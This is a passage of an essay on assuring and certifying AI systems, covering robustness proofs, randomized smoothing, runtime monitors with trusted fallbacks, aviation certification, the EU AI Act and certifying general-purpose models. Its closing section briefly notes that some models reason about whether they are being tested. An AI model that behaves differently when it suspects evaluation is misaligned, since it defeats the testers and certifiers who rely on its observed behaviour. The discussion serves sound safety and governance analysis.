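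For learned components, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. It matters because a tiny change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial input. A network f is locally robust around an image x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

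In words, no image within that distance of x gets a different label. A proof can cover infinitely many images at once. Suppose a toy detector takes two brightness values, a and b, and reports an obstacle whenever its score, 2a − b, is above 0.5. For an image with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the score is 1.1. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the detector reports an obstacle for every combination in that range. If each can change by up to 0.3, the score can fall to 0.2, so the proof fails and the values that give this score, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, are an adversarial input.

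Real networks are much harder to verify because they contain many units that work like switches, passing a value on if it is positive and sending zero if not. Whenever a small change to the image could flip a switch, an exact proof has to consider both cases. Three hundred undecided switches give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs therefore calculate rough limits on the network's values first, and split the problem into cases only where those limits leave the answer open.

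Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round in Lisbon, which again compared the programs' speed and how well they scale. The largest network that a program can handle depends on its design, the property to prove and the size of ε, so the limit can't be given as a single number of parameters.

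Randomized smoothing avoids the case-splitting. Engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each, and take the majority label. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies (with p above one half), a theorem guarantees that the majority label will not change within

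radius = σ × z(p)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. To measure the distance between two images, engineers square the change in each brightness value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "obstacle". By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that it would give another label to at most 0.3% of noisy copies. So p is at least 0.997, z(p) is about 2.75, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69.

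A radius of 0.69 is small for an image, even with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An ordinary colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, so a change of that size spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0018, less than half the smallest step that a standard image file records. Dimming the corridor lights for the night shift would change the image far more. Even if the network classified 100,000 copies the same way, the radius would rise only to about 1.0. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample.

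### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

A network can be locally robust and still give the wrong label. If it mistakes a person in a wheelchair for a trolley, a proof of robustness shows that it will keep making this mistake when the image changes slightly. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a formula that is true of all images containing a pedestrian and no others. It would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man half hidden by a van, and exclude a life-size poster and a reflection in a glass door. If they could write this formula, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network. Developers train networks on examples because people recognise pedestrians easily but can't state the rule they use.

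AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labour of verification, but they wouldn't remove this difficulty. A proof-checking program can reject a faulty proof whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can't check whether the theorem captures what people mean by "pedestrian".

Fisher's part of the 2021 chapter relates the limits of proof to how a system makes its decisions:

| Kind of system | What determines its decisions | What engineers can verify |
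|---|---|---|
| Automatic: follows a fixed sequence of actions | The programmer | The code, by formal proof |
| Trained: learns from examples before use | Whoever chose the training data | Often nothing by proof, so they mostly test |
| Adaptive: goes on learning during use | The environment | Only what tests and approximations show, since nobody can fully describe the environment |
| Fully autonomous: reasons from its own principles and beliefs | Its decision procedure | Whether the procedure always makes the best decision, given what the system knows |

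He is most hopeful about fully autonomous systems. Engineers can't list every decision such a system will make, but they can prove that it decides in the right way and for the right reasons. He considers it irresponsible to use autonomous systems in critical settings without such proof.

A proof about a robot's decision procedure is limited by the condition "given what the system knows". The hospital robot wrongly believed that the doorway was open, so such a proof would not have prevented the crash. In most modern robots, a trained network produces these beliefs, and Fisher says engineers can often only test components of this kind.

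Chatila demands a "provable" level of robustness and safety, and refers readers to Fisher's part of the chapter for the techniques. Fisher explains there that formal verification of a trained system is very difficult and often impossible. If "provable" means formally proved, few systems built around a trained network could meet Chatila's condition.

### Verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) is more optimistic. It calls for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, guarantees that they meet mathematically specified requirements. A verification program needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. It then reports whether the property holds and, if not, usually gives an example of a failure. All three inputs are difficult to produce for a car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may not be able to list all the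 features of the environment that matter, and if they allow for every conceivable behaviour by other drivers, the program will report many failures that could never happen.

Their best idea is to specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of trying to specify "pedestrian". For example, engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. They can state this property without referring to the learned component, so nobody has to define a person in pixels. They would then identify assumptions about the environment under which the car is certain to keep its distance. The car must be able to check these assumptions as it drives, so that it can detect when the guarantee no longer applies.

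This is a strong answer to the claim that proof is useless in an unpredictable world, because engineers needn't predict everything as long as the car can detect when it has left the conditions the proof covers. But the car has to check both its distance and the assumptions with its own sensors, so a glass door could still make the check fail. Seshia and his co-authors had extracted assumptions of this kind only in simple cases, and they said practical use would need more research.

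Of the approaches to assurance, this one is closest to Chatila's demand. It shares his goal of provable safety and his view that AI should meet the standards of other critical engineering. It also weakens his complaint that nobody can interpret a network's millions of parameters, because this matters much less if engineers can prove that the whole car is safe whatever its network reports. They still have to test the network if the proof assumes that it is usually right.

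### Simulation and runtime monitoring

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) doubt that anyone can prove a whole autonomous system safe. They call simulation and testing "the only realistic approach for global validation". Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, one of the main techniques of formal verification, so his doubts are unlikely to come from a prejudice against proof.

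Sifakis and Harel start from the number of things that can go wrong. Traditional safety engineers list the hazards and build a defence against each, but one list for driverless cars contains 176 types of hazard, and many depend on what people and animals do. Engineers can still prove that some parts are correct, such as the software that works out how to avoid a collision, but they have to assume that the learned parts work properly. Sifakis and Harel call this "relative verification".

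Simulation makes rare events easier to study. A road fleet might meet a few hundred construction closures in a year, while a simulator could stage 300,000. If the car handled them all, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than one closure in 100,000. This bound applies only to closures like those in the simulator. If the simulator's programmers forgot that workers sometimes move the cones, the real failure rate could be much higher. Sifakis and Harel therefore reject treating a low risk per simulated mile as nearly a guarantee of safety. They want developers to show which situations the simulation has covered and how simulated miles relate to real ones.

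For hazards that nobody foresaw, they recommend runtime monitoring, which Chatila and his LAAS colleagues had used in a simpler form by 2004. In this version, if the output of an untrusted system such as a neural network violates an essential safety property, a trusted monitor switches control to a simpler trusted system that can provide a minimal service, then switches it back once the untrusted system has recovered. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, both of which can be small. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so a warning 50 metres from an obstacle comes too late.

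Seshia and his co-authors disagree with this position less than their title suggests. They also recommend monitoring, and they count a simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification as a kind of formal verification. They disagree with it only about how much of a complete system engineers will ever be able to prove safe.

Chatila, Sifakis and Harel all complain that the makers of driverless cars have not designed for safety from the start, as the aerospace and rail industries have, and that systems based entirely on machine learning lack explainability. They disagree over "provable". If Chatila means a mathematical proof about the whole system, on Sifakis and Harel's view no driverless car can qualify, even one that injures far fewer people than human drivers do. If strong statistical evidence is enough, Waymo's injury record counts in its favour, though not for roads where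 its cars have driven little.

He could ask instead for proof of the monitor and the fallback, and for tests of everything else. This would suit the hospital robot if its monitor had a sensor that can detect glass. It would help less on the freeway, where a monitor would first have to recognise a construction closure from cones, signs and parked trucks. Engineers would probably have to train another network to do that.

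## Who should certify AI systems, and against what

In "Governance", the short passage after "Technical Trust" in the 2021 chapter, Chatila calls technical solutions "only one necessary condition" for trust, because nothing guarantees that companies will build them into commercial products unless some framework encourages or compels them to. He borrows four measures from other industries: technical standards, certification by independent and recognised authorities, audits, and regulations that make all of these compulsory. He also sees a role for ethics and for soft law, meaning codes and guidelines without legal force.

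The passage doesn't settle who the authorities should be or what they should check. Both matter, because a certificate can increase people's trust in a system without making it safer. For example, the hospital robot would have passed a check against the specification that omitted glass.

### How an aircraft function gets approved

Chatila often compares AI with aviation. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for software that levels an airliner off just before touchdown. Its engineers first ask what would happen if the function failed, and put each possible failure in a hazard class:

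| Hazard class | Worst likely effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few people on board die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
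| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

Engineers can often meet the target for hardware by duplicating components. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). This calculation doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same program share its bugs. Aviation authorities therefore ask for more rigorous software development as the hazard class rises, rather than a failure rate. The usual standard is DO-178C.

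At Level A, engineers break the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. One such requirement might be to start levelling off if the aircraft is below 50 feet and its two altimeters agree. The engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for. Their tests must show that each condition affects the outcome by itself, which takes three tests in this example. The software should start levelling off in the test where both conditions are true, but not in the two where only one is true. The aviation authority reviews the evidence before it certifies the design.

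This process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. MCAS had no learned component. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", and the US aviation authority had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The crashes support Chatila's insistence on independent authorities and show how much depends on the hazard class chosen at the start.

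### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Now suppose the manufacturer adds a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Engineers can still give it a hazard class and write an overall requirement, such as finding the runway from three kilometres away in daylight. But they can't break this down into requirements for each of the network's parameters. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also becomes almost useless. The program that runs a network consists mostly of short loops that multiply and add, so a test with a single photograph might exercise nearly every line without showing how the network handles snow.

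The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, recognises the problem in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The agency notes that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by passing requirements down to it, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. It therefore wants evidence about how developers chose and labelled their data, and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work. It also wants evidence that the model copes with new and disturbed inputs, and a plan for detecting any decline in performance once the system is in use.

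Under this approach, data partly replace detailed requirements, so a collection of snowy runway images might take the place of a written rule about snow. The data are harder to review, since a reader might notice that a list of requirements omits snow but can't look through a million images for what is missing. The agency therefore asks developers to declare the operating conditions and then show that the data cover them. This helps only if the declaration is complete, and the hospital engineers would probably have left glass doors out of their declaration too.

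These European rules are still proposals. EASA published its first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The September 2026 paper doesn't list this second proposal among the agency's recent work. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of further guidance on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and on operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

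Chatila complained in 2021 that AI developers had neglected methods that were standard in aeronautics. He had a point about testing, independence and stating requirements. But five years later, aviation regulators are still working out how to replace the part of those methods that does not work for learned components.

### The European Union's route

The EU has also tried to set requirements for AI in general. In 2019 the Commission's expert group, on which Chatila sat, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust and to meet seven key requirements. In "Governance", Chatila picks out transparency and accountability as the two that he thinks directly concern governance. Transparency includes keeping records that make decisions traceable and explaining them in a way that suits the person concerned. Accountability includes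 audits and a way for people to get redress. The guidelines are voluntary, and they don't specify how robust a system must be.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include exam scoring, sorting job applicants' CVs, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, and the lowest level covers systems with minimal or no risk.

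According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the article on robustness, systems should be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no number, so nobody can derive a figure like aviation's one in a billion from the Act alone.

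Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists by name, including CV sorting and credit scoring, providers do the assessment themselves. Outside assessors take part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed their approval, such as many medical devices. A provider's assessment of its own product isn't certification in Chatila's sense. For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law, and EASA's 2025 proposal is a response to the Act.

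Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria an engineer can check. If a system conforms to a standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this delay, EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

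By October 2026 the EU had recognised one standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard covers a provider's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control of development. A provider could therefore conform to it and still train a poor model, although good management makes this less likely.

The standards that deal more directly with how AI systems behave are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the evaluation of computer vision. The framework for conformity assessment is also still a draft. ISO and IEC have published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but an international standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU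 unless the EU recognises it.

Who writes the standards is also contentious. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how they are written. This matters to Chatila's demand for independence because an independent assessor can do little about a standard that the industry has written to suit itself.

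### What the IEEE standards check

IEEE has finished some standards of its own, which grew out of the initiative Chatila chaired. The standards cover different things, and a buyer who sees IEEE's name on a product could easily assume they cover more than they do.

IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At the lower levels, users get documentation and training material. At level 3, they can ask the system to explain what it has just done. A nurse could ask the hospital robot why it had driven forward, and the robot might truthfully answer that it had detected no obstacle. The robot could score well on transparency and still hit the glass door, though its answer would help engineers find the fault.

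IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design, sets out ways to measure and test how well an autonomous system limits harm when something goes wrong, which brings it closer to Chatila's work on fault tolerance. Testers might cut off the laser scanner and check that the robot stops. This tests the fallback's behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned component. It wouldn't reveal the glass door problem unless someone thought to include a case in which the scanner works normally but still misses the obstacle.

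IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, assesses products and services on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Assessors compare evidence from the organisation with a set of criteria. The bias assessment may include measurements of a model's outputs, such as error rates for men and women. But the scheme assesses ethics and doesn't set a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

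IEEE 7009 involves testing a system's behaviour, CertifAIEd may draw on such tests, and IEEE 7001 mainly concerns what people can find out about the system. None of the three could replace an airworthiness certificate.

### Safety-first and risk-based rules

In May 2024 Chatila discussed regulation on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American organisation for ethics in international affairs. The Council's summary of *Beneficial AI* (2024) describes a focus on "safety-first approaches over risk-focused frameworks" and mentions parallels with aviation. The wording is the Council's, not Chatila's, and the summary defines neither term. A reasonable reading is that safety-first rules forbid anyone to sell a system until its maker has shown that it is safe, while risk-focused rules set the maker's duties according to how much harm the system could do.

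On this reading, aviation belongs in both groups. Its hazard classes require more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and EASA describes its approach as "risk-based". But a manufacturer must also satisfy the authority before an airliner carries passengers.

Supporters of risk-based rules can point out that most AI systems can't do much damage. It would be absurd to require the evidence used in aviation for a program that sorts holiday photographs, and the cost would drive small companies out of business. Delay can also hurt people. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, holding them back for unnecessary paperwork leads to avoidable injuries, even if nobody can identify the victims. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that even the EU's risk-based Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only postponed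 the problem.

The argument for safety-first rules is that a risk-based law requires somebody to classify a system before anyone fully understands it, and a danger nobody has noticed will tend to put it in too low a class. Boeing made this kind of mistake with MCAS, an ordinary program written by people who knew aircraft well. Under a safety-first rule, that lack of understanding counts against releasing the system. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another contributor to the 2021 chapter, noted at a UN event on AI governance that an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before sale and that a medicine has to go through extensive clinical trials.

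Russell also said that the opacity of deep learning makes such standards hard to apply to AI. This weakens the comparison with aircraft more than the one with medicines, since regulators approve some drugs based on trial results without knowing how the drugs work.

Both sides can be right about different systems. Most software doesn't need approval before release, but a system that could kill people does, and its maker should have to provide the evidence for that approval. The AI Act grades systems by risk, as aviation does, and requires providers of high-risk systems to show that they comply before sale. It falls short of Chatila's model because many of those providers assess their own compliance and because the requirements are vague.

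### Auditors and certifiers

Chatila asks for both audits and certification. An auditor examines a company's records and practices and reports what they find, for example that the company promised to test every model for dangerous abilities but skipped the tests twice. A certifier decides whether a particular system meets stated requirements, and where the law makes a certificate compulsory, a refusal keeps the system off the market. An auditor's criticism may embarrass a company, but it doesn't stop a release unless some other rule gives it that effect.

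An audit of this kind, like EN 18286, covers a company's controls rather than the behaviour of its models. It can still be useful, because an outsider with access to internal records may find problems that no test of the finished product would reveal. Its usefulness depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see, and on whether an auditor who reports problems gets hired again.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

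Even if a regulator has good standards and independent certifiers, a certificate describes only one version of a system. Developers may retrain a model every month, which would make its certificate out of date within a month.

Regulators already have ways to handle changes to certified products. An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for changes to that design. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore agree in advance that it will retrain its model on new images, and specify the tests each version must pass.

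Those tests can require an impractical amount of driving. If a driverless car company updated its software monthly and repeated RAND's 275-million-mile demonstration each time, it would have to drive about as far every month as Waymo had driven in total up to June 2026. Regulators would have to accept simulation and shorter tests for most updates, and these can miss a new fault in a rare situation. Refusing updates isn't safe either, since the approved version would keep its known faults.

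The design of Chatila's early robots may offer a better solution. The R2C checker stood between the planner and the motors, so engineers could replace the planner without changing the short list of forbidden actions. If a certifier approves a monitor and a fallback that can keep the system safe whatever the learned component does, retraining that component leaves much of the safety case intact. EASA's paper applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if someone fully and independently verifies that output. This approach works only where a check is possible, and nobody has a simple check that reliably recognises a construction closure.

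The objection doesn't rule out certification in general, but it does mean that a certificate must name the version it covers. It also gives developers who want frequent updates a strong reason to keep safety-critical functions out of the learned component.

### Certifying general-purpose models

The approval process for aircraft works only if someone can list the operating conditions. People may use a large language model to summarise a contract or to suggest a dose of medicine, and nobody could gather test data that represent everything they will ask of it. If the developer declares narrow conditions to make testing possible, most users will ignore them.

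One reply is to certify each application instead of the model. A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters can state who will use it, for which patients, and which doctor must check each letter. Assessors can then test the system on letters like those the hospital writes. The AI Act's high-risk categories work in roughly this way, because they depend mostly on what a system is for. But thousands of applications may depend on the same model, and the hospital's supplier usually can't inspect that model or control its updates. A fault in it could reach all those applications at once, and each assessor would have seen only a small part of the problem.

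The EU therefore also regulates the models themselves. Slides on the Act from EASA (2024) describe a stricter tier for models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or that the EU's AI Office designates for other reasons, such as their capabilities. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The amount of computing used in training is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but officials can apply the threshold without predicting every use.

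These duties don't include certification. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It pointed developers to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that following a recognised standard would. A certifier would therefore have no official European standard to assess such a model against.

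A certifier could still run a narrower test of whether a model does certain forbidden things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is like specifying a car's minimum distance from obstacles without defining a pedestrian. But "helping" is much harder to define than a distance in metres, and some models produce reasoning about whether they are being tested. Such a certificate would record that particular testers, using particular methods, failed to make one version of the model misbehave. That would be useful, but it would provide much less assurance than an airworthiness certificate gives passengers.
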